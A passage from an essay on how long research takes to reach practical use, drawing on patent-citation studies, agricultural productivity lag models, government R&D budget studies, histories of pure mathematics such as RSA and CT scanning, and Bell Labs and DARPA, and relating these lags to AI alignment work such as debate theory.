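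Patents had cited 97 of the papers (about 6%), and 860 (49%) had code on GitHub. Septiandri and colleagues report an average lag of about one year for code and more than eight years for patents.

Septiandri and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method, so the eight-year figure probably means that the estimated share of papers cited by a patent was still below half when the data ended. It can't be an average of completed cases, because no paper in the study had more than about eight years in which a patent could cite it. The true median could be 9 years or 30, or there may be no median, as with Ineichen's therapies.

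The 49% figure for code is too high for responsible AI research in general, because about 58,000 papers entered the original pool because they had public code. The researchers also removed papers with few citations, which probably raised both percentages. And they counted the first time anyone bookmarked or copied the code, which is much less than a company using it in a product. The one-year lag shows that other people can get a working version of an idea very quickly, but not how long they take to rely on it.

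### A field that patents little

An AI developer can read about an alignment technique and use it in the next training run without applying for a patent. Even if every developer did this, a study of patents could still count the technique as unused. The share of papers that patents cite, 4 to 7%, is therefore a poor estimate of p for alignment, and is probably too low for techniques that developers can apply directly.

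A company might also cite an alignment paper in a patent on a product feature to satisfy the disclosure rules, but never change how it trains its models. Researchers who counted such citations as payoffs would overestimate p.

The lags transfer to AI alignment a little better than the shares do, at least as a warning against expecting immediate use. Even in close fields, inventors typically cite papers 7 to 10 years old. But part of that lag comes from preparing and examining patents, which a developer adopting an openly published method can skip. The difference between fields is probably more reliable than any single number, because it doesn't depend much on patent law. Other researchers usually have to turn a theorem into an algorithm and then a tested method, whether or not anybody patents the result.

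A better study for alignment would keep the citation network but replace the patents with the technical reports that developers publish about their models. A paper that a report cites as part of a model's training would be at distance 1, and the theory behind that paper would be at distance 2 or more. The study would still miss techniques that companies keep secret, and researchers would have to check whether each citation described something the developer had done.

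## Economic estimates of when research raises productivity

A patent citation connects one paper to one invention, but economists also estimate how many years pass before increased government spending on research helps farms and factories produce more. They usually measure the effect on productivity, which is output relative to inputs such as labour, land and machinery. This captures uses of research that nobody patented or cited. It also avoids survivorship bias, because total spending includes money spent on failed projects. However, many other things also change productivity, which makes the effect of research hard to isolate.

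### The distributed lag model

In a distributed lag model, each year's research spending affects output over many later years:

**effect of research in year t = w₀ × R(t) + w₁ × R(t − 1) + w₂ × R(t − 2) + … + w_L × R(t − L)**

R(t) is spending in year t, R(t − 1) is spending the year before, and L is the longest lag the model allows. The weight w₂, for example, measures how much a dollar spent two years ago matters now.

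Suppose the weights for lags of 0 to 5 years are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A government spends $100 million on research every year except 2030, when it spends $200 million.

| Year | Weight on 2030 spending | Weighted sum of all spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0 | 100 |
| 2031 | 0.1 | 110 |
| 2032 | 0.2 | 120 |
| 2033 | 0.4 | 140 |
| 2034 | 0.2 | 120 |
| 2035 | 0.1 | 110 |
| 2036 | 0 | 100 |

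The extra money has its largest effect after three years and none after six. When the weights add up to one, as they do here, economists call the weighted sum a knowledge stock. They then estimate how much productivity rises when the stock grows by 1%.

*Research Lags Revisited* (Alston, Pardey and Ruttan, 2008) explains the rise, peak and decline with the example of a new crop variety. Breeding and testing take 5 to 10 years and bring no benefit during that time. Farmers then adopt the variety gradually, so the yearly benefit peaks 15 to 25 years after the work began. The benefit continues for another ten years or more, until pests overcome the variety or a better one replaces it.

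The peak therefore comes well after first use. A crop variety that farmers first plant in year 8 may raise productivity most around year 20, so these weights can't simply replace G(t), the share of successful results that have reached use within t years.

### Why economists assume a shape

The weights are hard to estimate individually because there are so many of them and because research budgets change slowly. A model in which one American state's farm productivity depends on 50 years of research by 48 states and the federal government has about 2,500 weights. If spending in 1960 was almost the same as in 1961, economists can't tell from the data which year's money raised output.

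Economists therefore assume a shape for the weights and estimate only the few numbers that define it. Zvi Griliches, a pioneer of this research, recommended this approach in 1979, writing that "our desires have to be kept within the bounds of our means" (quoted by Alston and colleagues).

One common shape is a trapezoid, in which the weights rise in a straight line, stay level for some years and then fall in a straight line. Another is the gamma distribution, which gives a smooth hump. It sets the weight at a lag of k years in proportion to:

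**(k + 1)^(δ/(1 − δ)) × λ^k**

Here δ and λ are between 0 and 1. The first part of the formula grows with k and the second part shrinks, so the weights can rise and then fall. If δ is 0.9 and λ is 0.7, the formula becomes (k + 1)⁹ × 0.7^k, which peaks at 24 years.

Studies of industrial research mostly use geometrically declining weights instead. The current year's spending counts the most, and each earlier year counts for a fixed percentage less than the year after it, often 15%. This assumes that research is most useful in the year the money is spent.

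Assuming a shape for the lag weights without testing it can largely determine the estimated lag. With the 15% geometric weights, 83% of the total effect of research comes within ten years, compared with only about 1% with the gamma weights above.

Limiting the lag also distorts the results. If a model omits spending from more than 20 years ago, and the states that spent heavily then still spend heavily now, its estimate of the benefits of recent research will include benefits from older research. Alston and colleagues suspect this is one reason studies with short lags tend to report high returns.

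The same issue affects the debate about whether ideas are becoming harder to find. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, criticise a well-known study for dividing each year's productivity growth by that year's number of researchers. If lags are long, much of that growth comes from earlier work by a smaller number of researchers.

### Agricultural research

Agriculture has the best data for testing these shapes. Alston, Andersen and colleagues (2010), in *The Economic Returns to U.S. Public Agricultural Research*, compared farm productivity in 48 American states from 1949 to 2002 with public spending on farm research since 1890. Their model allowed research in one state to raise productivity in others with a similar mix of crops and livestock, and adjusted for weather using the condition of pastures.

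Of the 64 gamma distributions tested, all with a maximum lag of 50 years, the best fit peaked at 24 years, and most of the effect was over by year 35. A 1% increase in a state's own knowledge stock raised its productivity by about 0.32%.

The 24-year peak is uncertain. The best-fitting versions of the model were nearly indistinguishable, so the team saw no point in a finer search. When they assumed that each extra unit of knowledge raises productivity by a fixed amount, rather than that each percentage increase in knowledge raises it by a fixed percentage, the peak moved to 13 years. They preferred the 24-year model because it performed better statistically and matched their prior expectations. Andersen, who had worked on the 24-year estimate, later called the econometric evidence on lag distributions "especially weak" in *Knowledge productivity and the returns to agricultural research*.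 He also warned that leaving out private research, for which long records seldom exist, can make public research look more productive than it is.

Other evidence still favours long lags in agriculture. In 1989 Philip Pardey and Barbara Craig let the data determine the weights more freely, and found that lags of at least 30 years might be needed to capture all the effects of research. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's agricultural college, the economist Jean-Paul Chavas and a colleague found that public research has its main effect after 15 to 25 years, while private research peaks after 5 to 10. The difference may arise because companies choose projects closer to a product, so it doesn't show that moving a project into a company would speed it up.

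The histories of individual crops also fit these estimates. Applied work on hybrid corn began at least 20 years before farmers planted much of it, and 40 years before its share of the crop stopped rising. In Mexico, Norman Borlaug cut the time needed to breed a wheat variety from about 10 years to 5 by growing two generations a year at different sites. But farmers don't switch to new varieties at once, and in 2003 the average wheat variety in American fields was about 12 years old.

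New products can also build on old research. Pioneer 2375, a wheat variety released in 1989, has 133 documented varieties and breeding lines in its family tree, and nearly a quarter of them date from before 1920.

In *R&D lags in economic models*, Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025) compared the competing models using long-run American farm data. They rejected the models common in studies of industry and economic growth and again preferred a 50-year gamma distribution. This is good evidence against using the geometric model for farms, but weaker evidence about software or machinery, which don't depend on growing seasons. In *Slow Magic*, Alston, Pardey and colleagues (2023) argue that the lags in industrial research are also longer than most economists assume. They rightly note that research can't have its greatest effect before it is finished, but that alone doesn't justify a peak at 24 years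 in other industries.

### Scientific papers and manufacturing

In a 1990 study of American manufacturing, James Adams measured research by counting scientific papers in each field rather than adding up spending. For each industry, he gave the most weight to the fields whose scientists it employed. He estimated that knowledge took roughly 20 years to raise productivity after it appeared in papers. The lag would be longer if counted from the start of the research.

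Alston and colleagues report that Adams also estimated that basic research loses 9 to 13% of its value a year. At those rates, half of the value is gone within about 5 to 7 years. This estimate measures how quickly the benefit fades, so it is compatible with the 20-year lag, which measures how long the benefit takes to arrive. Economists who use a rate like this without a waiting period get the geometric model.

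Adams's result suggests that long lags aren't limited to crop research. But counting papers gives a minor result the same weight as a major discovery. The number of papers has also grown in many fields at the same time, so it is hard to tell which lag or field was responsible for a rise in productivity.

### Government research budgets

A long-term comparison of spending and productivity can't easily show cause and effect. A government might spend more on research because the economy is doing well or because a promising technology has just appeared. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023, revised December 2025) tries to avoid this problem by studying budget changes that had other causes.

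They examined every major postwar change in the research money that Congress granted to five federal agencies or their predecessors, including the Department of Defense, NASA and the National Institutes of Health. They excluded nearly one in five changes that seemed to be responses to the economy. They then used quarterly data from 1948 to 2021 to measure what happened over the 15 years after each remaining change. Unlike a gamma model, this method estimates the effect at each horizon separately, so it doesn't need to assume that the effect rises and falls in a particular pattern.

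After an unexpected increase in non-defence research budgets, the effects came in this order:

| What increased | Years after the budget change |
|---|---|
| Number of researchers | About 3 to 8 |
| Government research spending | Peak at about 6 |
| Government R&D capital (accumulated research, less depreciation) | Peak at 8 to 10 |
| Patents, weighted by economic value | 7 to 13 |
| New science and engineering doctorates | From 7 or 8, with a peak at about 10 |
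| Business productivity | Clear increase at 8 to 15 |

When a budget change raised government R&D capital by 1% at its peak, productivity was eventually about 0.2% higher. Part of the delay was administrative, since spending hardly changed for the first year and a half. That part doesn't apply to a researcher who already has funding.

Productivity was still close to its highest level when the 15 years ended, so the study can't show when the effect peaks. A peak at 24 years, as in agriculture, would fit these results. When Fieldhouse and Mertens excluded NASA, which accounted for the largest budget changes, the effect was about the same size and came somewhat sooner, but the estimates were much less precise.

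Increases in defence research had no clear long-run effect on business productivity. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that secrecy limits the spread of military knowledge, and note that the extra defence money went mostly into development, while a larger share of the non-defence money went into basic research. The benefits may also take longer than 15 years to appear. The question remains open because two other 2025 papers they cite did find gains, one by Juan Antolin-Diaz and Paolo Surico after increases in military spending, and one by Enrico Moretti and colleagues from defence research in a group of rich countries. If secrecy is the explanation, alignment techniques that companies keep to themselves might spread slowly for the same reason.

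Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate the return on non-defence research at 140 to 210%. They find that a 1% increase in government R&D capital raises business output by an estimated 0.11% or so. That capital averaged 6.6% of GDP, so a 1% increase equals 0.066% of GDP. Each additional dollar of capital therefore adds very roughly 0.11/0.066, or $1.70, to yearly output.

### Mansfield's surveys of firms

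The economist Edwin Mansfield found a much shorter lag in *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), which surveyed research executives at 76 large American firms in seven industries, including drugs, metals and information processing. According to the executives, about 11% of the new products and 9% of the new processes their firms introduced between 1975 and 1985 would have been impossible to develop, or delayed by at least a year, without recent academic research. On average, these reached the market about 7 years after the academic finding.

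Larger firms tended to take longer, by about 0.4 years for every extra billion dollars of annual sales. The average time was 6.4 years for innovations that academic research had helped a great deal but that the firm could have developed anyway.

Mansfield counted only research done within 15 years of the product's introduction, so no lag in his data could exceed 15 years. If true lags were spread evenly between 0 and 60 years, with an average of 30, a survey with this limit would give an average of about 7.5 years. Mansfield chose the limit to be cautious, and acknowledged that some observers, particularly in the drug industry, thought it was too short.

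The limit may not explain the whole difference from the productivity studies. Mansfield cites an earlier study by Gellman, which had no such limit and found an average lag of 7.2 years for innovations from 1953 to 1973. But Gellman's cases seem to have begun with an invention at a university, which is closer to a product than most findings.

Mansfield's count also starts later and stops earlier than a productivity study's. He counted from the last academic finding a product needed until the product first went on sale. Suppose a project takes 3 years to produce its finding, the product goes on sale 7 years later, and its use peaks 14 years after that. Mansfield would correctly record a lag of 7 years, and a distributed lag model of research spending would correctly show a peak at 24 years.

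Mansfield repeated the survey in a 1998 update, *Academic research and industrial innovation*, which covers 77 firms and the years 1986 to 1994, with the same 15-year limit. According to AcaWiki's summary of the update, the lag had become significantly shorter.

For alignment, Mansfield's end point is close to the first use of a technique by one developer, while that of the productivity studies is closer to its spread through a whole industry. Seven years is still a poor estimate of the median lag for academic alignment research, because Mansfield's survey left out findings that took longer than 15 years and findings that no firm ever used.

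### What a delay costs

Economists care about the lag partly because it affects how much research is worth. Bryan and Williams (2021), in *Innovation*, describe a calculation by Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers in which research returns up to 67% a year to society if it pays off immediately. After adjustments for slow diffusion and several other factors, the return is at least 20%.

Morris and colleagues cite three estimates of the annual return on British cardiovascular research, which differ only in the assumed lag: 13% for 10 years, 9% for 17 years and 6% for 25 years. As a simplified example, if £1 of research produces a single benefit worth £4.33 after 17 years, the return is 9% a year. If the same benefit takes 25 years, the return falls to 6%, and if it takes 10 years, the return rises to 16%. The published figure for 10 years is lower, at 13%, probably because real health benefits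 arrive over many years instead of all at once.

Economists usually discount future benefits by a few per cent a year, so their value falls gradually instead of dropping to zero at a deadline. This table compares discounting with a deadline for a result worth 100 on arrival. In the last column, the deadline is unknown and has a 10% chance of arriving each year.

| Years until the result arrives | Value today, discounted at 3% a year | Value with a deadline at 15 years | Expected value with a 10% chance of the deadline each year |
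|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74 | 100 | 35 |
| 17 | 61 | 0 | 17 |
| 25 | 48 | 0 | 7 |

Suppose a funder has to choose between a project that yields a benefit of 100 in 10 years and one that yields 300 in 25 years. Discounted at 3% a year, the fast project is worth 74 and the slow one 143. With a deadline at 15 years, the slow project is worth nothing. If the deadline instead has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and there is no other discounting, the fast project is worth about 35 and the slow one about 22. A constant yearly chance of a deadline works just like discounting, but 10% is a much higher rate than governments normally use for public projects.

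Slow research is worth more when the deadline is uncertain than when it is fixed. If benefits arrived according to the gamma weights with a peak at 24 years, only about 1% of them would come within a fixed deadline of ten years. If the deadline instead had a 10% chance of arriving each year, the average wait would still be about ten years, but the research would keep about 8% of its value because the deadline would sometimes come later. Ordinary discounting at 3% would leave 47% of the value.

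These percentages are probably too pessimistic for an alignment technique that reaches use in time. A wheat variety adds a little value each year that farmers grow it, so an early deadline removes most of its benefit even if they have already planted it. An alignment technique might do most of its good in a single training run, if that run produces the system that matters. The relevant delay is then the time until the right developer first uses the technique, which can be many years before the peak in a productivity study.

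## From pure mathematics to practical use

Mathematics was the field furthest from patents in Ahmadpoor and Jones's citation network, and its most famous applications came a century or more after the theorems behind them. Other mathematics found a use within a few years, usually because somebody developed it for a problem they already had. Theoretical alignment research has something in common with both kinds of mathematics.

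In 1940 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy argued that the best mathematics was almost entirely useless. His examples included number theory (the study of whole numbers) and relativity, and he thought it very unlikely that anyone would find a military use for either for many years. By "useful" he meant useful at the time or in the fairly near future, and he allowed that this might change. Number theory now protects military messages and online payments, and people often say Hardy was proved wrong, despite these qualifications.

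### Number theory and encryption

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. Cocks (2008), in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, recalls that managing these keys had become very labour-intensive by the 1960s. James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed that the receiver could give out one key for encrypting messages and keep another for decrypting them. Nobody at GCHQ could find a mathematical function that made this work.

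Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 after abandoning a doctorate in number theory. According to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, a colleague described Ellis's idea to him as a purely mathematical problem, and he worked out the basis of a solution at home that evening. GCHQ decided not to use it because the aim was to save money, and the necessary hardware was slow and expensive. It also kept the method secret until 1997.

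Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same idea as Ellis's in November 1976, also without a practical method. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found one, now called RSA, by April 1977. As Rivest, Shamir and Adleman explain in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, the receiver picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n and another number, e. The sender writes the message as a number M, raises it to the power e, divides by n and sends the remainder. The receiver raises this remainder to a secret power d and divides by n again. Euler's theorem, an eighteenth-century extension of a result that Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640, guarantees that the new remainder is M if:

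**e × d = 1 + a multiple of (p − 1) × (q − 1)**

For example, if p is 3 and q is 11, then n is 33 and (p − 1) × (q − 1) is 20. The values e = 3 and d = 7 work because 3 × 7 is 21, one more than 20. To encrypt the message 4, the sender cubes it to get 64 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. An eavesdropper could find d by splitting n into its prime factors, which is easy for 33 but impractical when p and q have hundreds of digits.

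The theorem had been available for centuries, but few people needed to exchange secrets with strangers, and nobody had a machine that could do the arithmetic. Diffie and Hellman begin their paper, quoted in Living Internet's *Public Key Cryptography (PKC) History*, by crediting cheap digital hardware with making new kinds of cryptography possible. Even then, adoption took more than a decade. Rivest (2026) recalls in *On the growth of cryptography* that the trio's 1980 prototype chip was unreliable. By 1989 encrypted email was widely deployed in the office software Lotus Notes, according to O'Reilly's *Electronic Mail Security*, but patents and export controls still slowed other systems in the early 1990s. The World Wide Web then greatly increased demand for encryption.

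Cocks found his method 33 years after Hardy wrote, and Lotus Notes came 16 years after that. Someone in 1940 who wanted practical results within 30 years would therefore have been right to take Hardy's advice about number theory. Hardy was much less reliable on quantum mechanics, which he called almost as useless. Physicists used it to develop the transistor in 1947.

### The Radon transform and CT scanning

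A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many directions and calculates a picture of a cross-section. Each beam's measurement gives only the total absorption along its path, so the computer has to work out how much each point absorbs. Suppose a beam through squares A and B loses 5 units, one through A and C loses 3, and one through B and C loses 6. Square A must then absorb (5 + 3 − 6)/2 = 1 unit.

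In 1917 the Austrian mathematician Johann Radon proved that a quantity's value at every point can be calculated from its totals along all possible lines, and he gave a formula for doing so. Doctors scanned the first patient with a CT scanner in 1971. Neither of the scanner's two inventors knew about Radon's theorem, so the 54-year gap doesn't measure how long the theorem took to reach use.

Allan Cormack, a physicist, came across the problem in 1956 while working part-time at a Cape Town hospital. In *Early Two-Dimensional Reconstruction and Recent Topics Stemming from It* (1979), he describes searching the literature, finding no solution and solving the problem himself over several years. His papers of 1963 and 1964 got almost no response. He learned of Radon's work only in the early 1970s, along with a 1936 solution from statistics and another from radio astronomy. Godfrey Hounsfield, who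 built the scanner at the British company EMI, knew of neither Radon's work nor Cormack's, according to the Nobel Prize's *With a little help from my friends*.

Scanners could not be built until computers were available, so the first scan would probably have happened at about the same time even if Radon had never published his theorem. Cormack might have saved a few years if he had known a mathematician who remembered Radon's paper, but the few who remembered it were using it to study differential equations.

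### Boolean algebra and Riemannian geometry

George Boole published an algebra of logic in 1847 whose symbols can stand for true or false statements. In 1937 Claude Shannon showed in his MIT master's thesis that the same algebra describes electrical switches. Two switches in series pass current only if both are closed, which corresponds to "and". Two in parallel pass current if either is closed, which corresponds to "or". An engineer can therefore simplify a circuit by simplifying a formula. "(A and B) or (A and C)" needs four switches, but the equivalent "A and (B or C)" needs only three.

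Shannon had studied Boole's algebra in a philosophy course and was looking after the relay circuits of a mechanical computer designed by Vannevar Bush. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had pointed out in 1886 that the algebra could be applied to electrical circuits, but only in a letter. Engineers had little use for the idea until telephone exchanges and calculating machines needed complicated circuits, as they did by the mid-1930s. In Japan, the engineer Akira Nakashima independently developed methods similar to Shannon's. Two people solved the problem soon after it arose, which suggests that the main obstacle had been the lack of a practical need.

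Riemannian geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces with any number of dimensions, took longer to be put to use. Peter Rowlett included it in *The unplanned impact of mathematics*, a collection of seven histories that *Nature* published in 2011. Bernhard Riemann introduced the main ideas in a lecture in 1854, and Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro began turning them into a practical method of calculation in 1892. In 1912 Albert Einstein asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, to help him apply this method to gravity, and Einstein published the general theory of relativity in 1915.

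Satellite navigation then needed atomic clocks and rockets. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the travel times of radio signals, so the satellites' clocks have to be extremely accurate. Because gravity is weaker in orbit, a GPS clock gains about 45 microseconds a day on a clock on the ground. The satellite's speed makes the clock lose about 7, which leaves a net gain of 38 microseconds. Light travels more than 11 kilometres in that time. After launching a test satellite in 1977, engineers left the correction for this gain switched off for the first few weeks, and the clock ran fast by almost exactly the predicted amount.

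GPS is a weaker example of pure mathematics reaching practical use than popular accounts suggest. Einstein predicted the effect of gravity on clocks in 1907, before he used Riemann's geometry. Engineers who had never heard of relativity could also have measured the drift in the satellites' clocks and corrected for it.

### Mathematics made for a problem

Linear programming is a way to find the best plan when resources are limited, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. It caught on much faster in the United States than in the Soviet Union. George Dantzig developed its standard method in 1947 to help the US Air Force with planning. Solving a test diet problem with 77 foods took about 120 person-days with desk calculators, but by 1952 economists had used linear programming to plan the blending of aviation fuel at an oil refinery. Leonid Kantorovich had worked out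 much of the same mathematics in the Soviet Union by 1939, for a plywood manufacturer. A few factories tried his methods, but Soviet economists mostly ignored them until the late 1950s, partly because they seemed to conflict with Marxist ideas about prices.

Shannon created information theory in 1948 to find out how much information a noisy telephone or radio channel can carry. He proved that each channel has a maximum rate, and that at any lower rate some code can make errors as rare as the user likes. The proof didn't provide a practical code. By 1969 NASA was using simpler error-correcting codes on spacecraft, but engineers didn't get close to Shannon's limit until 1993.

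In 1960 Robert Gallager completed a thesis at MIT on low-density parity-check codes, which add extra digits to a message so that the receiver can check it. Each check involves only a few digits, and the decoder revises its guesses until they satisfy all the checks. Decoding took too much computation for 1960s hardware, and most researchers forgot about the codes. David MacKay and Radford Neal rediscovered them in the mid-1990s, and in 2003 a European standards group chose them for satellite television. Practical use required both faster chips and someone to reconsider the codes.

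| Mathematics | Start | End | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's result, used in RSA | Statement, 1640 | Widely deployed encrypted email, 1989 | 349 |
| Riemannian geometry | Riemann's lecture, 1854 | GPS clock test, 1977 | 123 |
| Boolean algebra | Boole's book, 1847 | Shannon's thesis, 1937 | 90 |
| Low-density parity-check codes | Gallager's thesis, 1960 | Choice for television standard, 2003 | 43 |
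| Information theory | Shannon's paper, 1948 | Codes on Mars spacecraft, 1969 | 21 |
| Public-key cryptography | Diffie and Hellman's paper, 1976 | Widely deployed encrypted email, 1989 | 13 |
| Linear programming | Dantzig's method, 1947 | Refinery planning, 1952 | 5 |

Public-key cryptography took 13 years to reach practical use if we count from 1976, and 349 years if we count from Fermat. The shorter figure is more relevant to someone about to work on a known problem.

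### The theorems nobody used

Rowlett argues that nobody can predict which pure mathematics will be useful, so society should let mathematicians follow their curiosity and wait. The collection shows that p, the share of results that ever reach use, is above zero for pure mathematics, and that some lags exceed a century. It can't show how large p is, because Rowlett asked historians of mathematics specifically for stories of unplanned impact. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam guessed in the 1970s that his colleagues were publishing about 200,000 theorems a year, so seven successes would be compatible with almost any value of p.

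Some of the seven are also weak examples. Probability theory began with a practical problem, since gamblers wanted to know their odds. Scientists were still investigating applications of another result, a paradox in which alternating between two losing games produces a winning one. A better example shows an engineer going to look for mathematics. In the 1960s Gordon Lang was searching for anything that might improve modems, and he learned about dense ways to pack spheres in eight dimensions from the geometer Donald Coxeter. Lang used one of them in a modem in the 1970s. (Coxeter was "appalled".)

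Phipps, in *17 years from research to impact*, summarises average lags by field in 264 case studies from the Hong Kong government's 2020 assessment of university research. The averages range from 7 years for planning and surveying to 19 for dentistry, with philosophy at 16.5. Phipps gives no separate figure for mathematics, but says that all the remaining fields fall between the two extremes. The assessment counted only research and impact within set periods, so it would have excluded a lag as long as Boole's. Universities also submitted only their successes.

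Meagher and Martin (2017), in *Slightly dirty maths*, studied 209 case studies from the mathematics section of Britain's 2014 assessment and surveyed heads of mathematics departments. Only 29 people responded. Of these, 91% agreed that a long time generally passes before mathematics has an impact, though the survey answers don't give a length of time. 64% had seen other disciplines pick up their department's results later, and 82% named work with other disciplines as a route to impact, which fits the histories of Shannon, Cocks and Lang.

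### Where theoretical alignment belongs

The theory of debate between AI models is a good test case. It resembles linear programming in many ways. A practical problem prompted it, and its inventors could draw on existing mathematics, because complexity theorists had worked out by 1981 what a judge can learn from a game between two perfect players. Some of its researchers have worked at AI companies, so a useful result wouldn't have to wait decades for somebody who knows both the mathematics and the practical problem.

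In other ways, debate is closer to Gallager's codes or even to Riemann's geometry. The proofs matter most for AI systems that are much more capable than their judges in almost every respect, and such systems may not exist yet. Gallager knew what channel noise was like and lacked only the hardware. Debate theorists have to guess how future models will behave, including whether training will produce debaters that play anything like the idealised game. If they guess wrong, the proofs will still be correct, but developers may have no use for them.

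Fast chips made Gallager's codes useful, and the codes have stayed useful since. Very capable AI could also make debate theory useful, but soon afterwards it could be too late for the theory to help. A debate protocol that only becomes practical once such systems exist might therefore have months rather than decades to reach use. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing protocols on current models, but the results may not carry over to more capable ones.

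On balance, debate belongs with mathematics developed for a specific problem, so the 13 years for public-key cryptography is a more sensible comparison than the 123 for Riemannian geometry, though both figures come from research that succeeded. There is less reason to expect the shorter lag for a general theory of agents that doesn't address any particular training method. AI systems can now produce proofs, but in most of these histories people were waiting for a problem, a machine or a workable method, not for a proof. Cost could also delay debate, as it delayed Cocks's method, if running two debaters and a judge makes training much more expensive.

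## Discovery to use at Bell Labs, DARPA and in computing

Mathematics tended to be used soonest when somebody already had the problem it solved. Bell Labs and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), both famous for turning ideas into working technology, had this advantage for much of their research because each had a known user. If having a user made them fast, alignment research inside an AI company might be fast too. But an organisation can also have short lags between discovery and use because it chooses problems that others have nearly solved.

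### Four inventions at Bell Labs

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system until 1984. AT&T also owned Western Electric, which made its equipment.

| Invention | First result | First use | Wide use | Years to first use | Years to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | Working device, 1947 | Telephone equipment, 1952 | Most new computers, about 1960 | 5 | About 13 |
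| Silicon solar cell | Working device, 1954 | Trial on a rural telephone line, 1955 | 1% of the world's electricity, about 2015 | 1 | About 61 |
| Laser | Working device, 1960 | Eye surgery, 1961 | Millions of compact disc players, about 1985 | 1 | About 25 |
| Cellular telephony | Written proposal, 1947 | Commercial service, 1983 | One subscription for every two Americans, about 2003 | 36 | About 56 |

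The transistor began with a problem in telephone exchanges. In 1936 Mervin Kelly, Bell Labs' director of research, told the physicist William Shockley that he wanted electronic switches to replace the exchanges' mechanical relays. Two of Shockley's colleagues, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, demonstrated the first transistor in 1947. The telephone system was using transistors within five years, but AT&T didn't open its first large electronic exchange until 1965, 29 years after Kelly described the problem.

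The solar cell also came from work on a telephone problem. Batteries failed quickly in hot, humid places. The cell worked on a rural telephone line but cost far too much for ordinary service. Satellites, which had few other sources of power, began using solar cells in 1958.

Arthur Schawlow of Bell Labs and Charles Townes, a consultant there, published the theory of the laser in 1958, but Theodore Maiman built the first working laser at another company, Hughes. Telephone companies needed reliable semiconductor lasers and clear glass fibres before they could use the invention, and they first sent ordinary calls by optical fibre in 1977.

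Cellular telephony took longest to reach first use, although AT&T already had customers for mobile calls. According to IEEE's *Calling on the Road* (2025), by 1948 the company had car telephones in almost 100 cities and highway corridors. The equipment weighed 80 pounds, and a single central transmitter could handle only a few calls at once. In a 1947 memo, Bell Labs engineer Douglas Ring had proposed dividing the country into small zones, or cells, and switching each call to a new frequency as the caller moved between them. Morven's *More information on "Ring's Ma Bell"* quotes the memo: "The final objective cannot be realized for a long time to come."

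AT&T (2023) attributes the wait to the lack of microprocessors and electronic switching, which took a few more decades to arrive. The last part of the delay was regulatory. After Motorola demonstrated a handheld telephone in 1973, the Federal Communications Commission took eight years to decide what to do, according to IEEE-USA InSight. AT&T had a trial system running in Chicago by 1978, with about 2,000 users (RCR Wireless, *Cellular History*), so the technology already worked during the final five years of the delay.

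### What Bell Labs supplied

Kelly's request gave researchers a problem worth solving. AT&T could use the solution itself rather than find a buyer, and Western Electric could manufacture it. Bell Labs also stationed some engineers at Western Electric's factories, where they helped turn a delicate laboratory device into one that workers could mass-produce.

People also carried the knowledge outside the company. Gordon Teal, who had grown the pure crystals that good transistors required, left for Texas Instruments, which sold the first commercial silicon transistor in 1954. AT&T began licensing the transistor to other manufacturers in 1952, partly because the government was suing it as a monopoly. Hearing-aid makers were among the first to use the device.

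Common ownership could also keep an invention out of use. Bell Labs had built a telephone answering machine by 1934, but AT&T shelved it, partly because managers feared that people would say less on the telephone if someone could record them.

### How DARPA works

DARPA, founded in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, has no laboratories of its own. Cheney and Van Atta describe an agency built around programme managers, who typically serve for three to five years, in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*. A manager collects ideas from researchers and the armed forces, designs a programme with specific technical goals, and pays companies and universities to do the work. The agency often funds a small study first and is willing to cancel projects that perform badly.

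Managers at DARPA have to answer a list of questions written by George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the mid-1970s. They include who would care if the project succeeded, how long it would take, and what tests would show progress halfway through and at the end. A proposal for alignment research could answer the same questions, though someone working on a general theory of agents might find it difficult to estimate how long the work would take.

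Short appointments at DARPA bring in people who know the latest research, but they can interrupt a project before anyone uses its results. For *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, Richardson, Larriva and Tennyson (2001) interviewed managers who said that awarding a contract could take up to a year of a four-year term. New managers were often more interested in starting their own programme than in finishing a predecessor's.

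### The ARPANET, stealth aircraft and self-driving vehicles

In 1966 Robert Taylor, a manager at DARPA (then called ARPA), obtained money for a network linking the computers of researchers the agency funded. The network, the ARPANET, carried its first message in 1969. In 1974 Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published a design for connecting separate networks, and the ARPANET switched to the resulting standard in 1983. About half of American adults were online by 2000. Taylor's project therefore took 3 years to reach first use and 34 years to reach wide use. The National Science Foundation paid for much of the work in the 1980s and early 1990s, so DARPA's part ended long before most people benefited.

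In 1974, DARPA started studying stealth aircraft, which are hard for radar to detect. A prototype flew in 1977, the Air Force received its first operational aircraft in 1981, and stealth aircraft were a clear success in the 1991 Gulf War. Seven years from first study to delivery is very quick for a new kind of combat aircraft. To save time, officials skipped the usual development and prototyping stage between the demonstration and the operational design.

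Builders of secret reconnaissance aircraft had already used some methods of reducing radar reflections. In 1962, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a theory of how edges scatter radio waves, and an engineer at Lockheed later used it to calculate which shapes would reflect least. The first delivery came 19 years after Ufimtsev published his theory.

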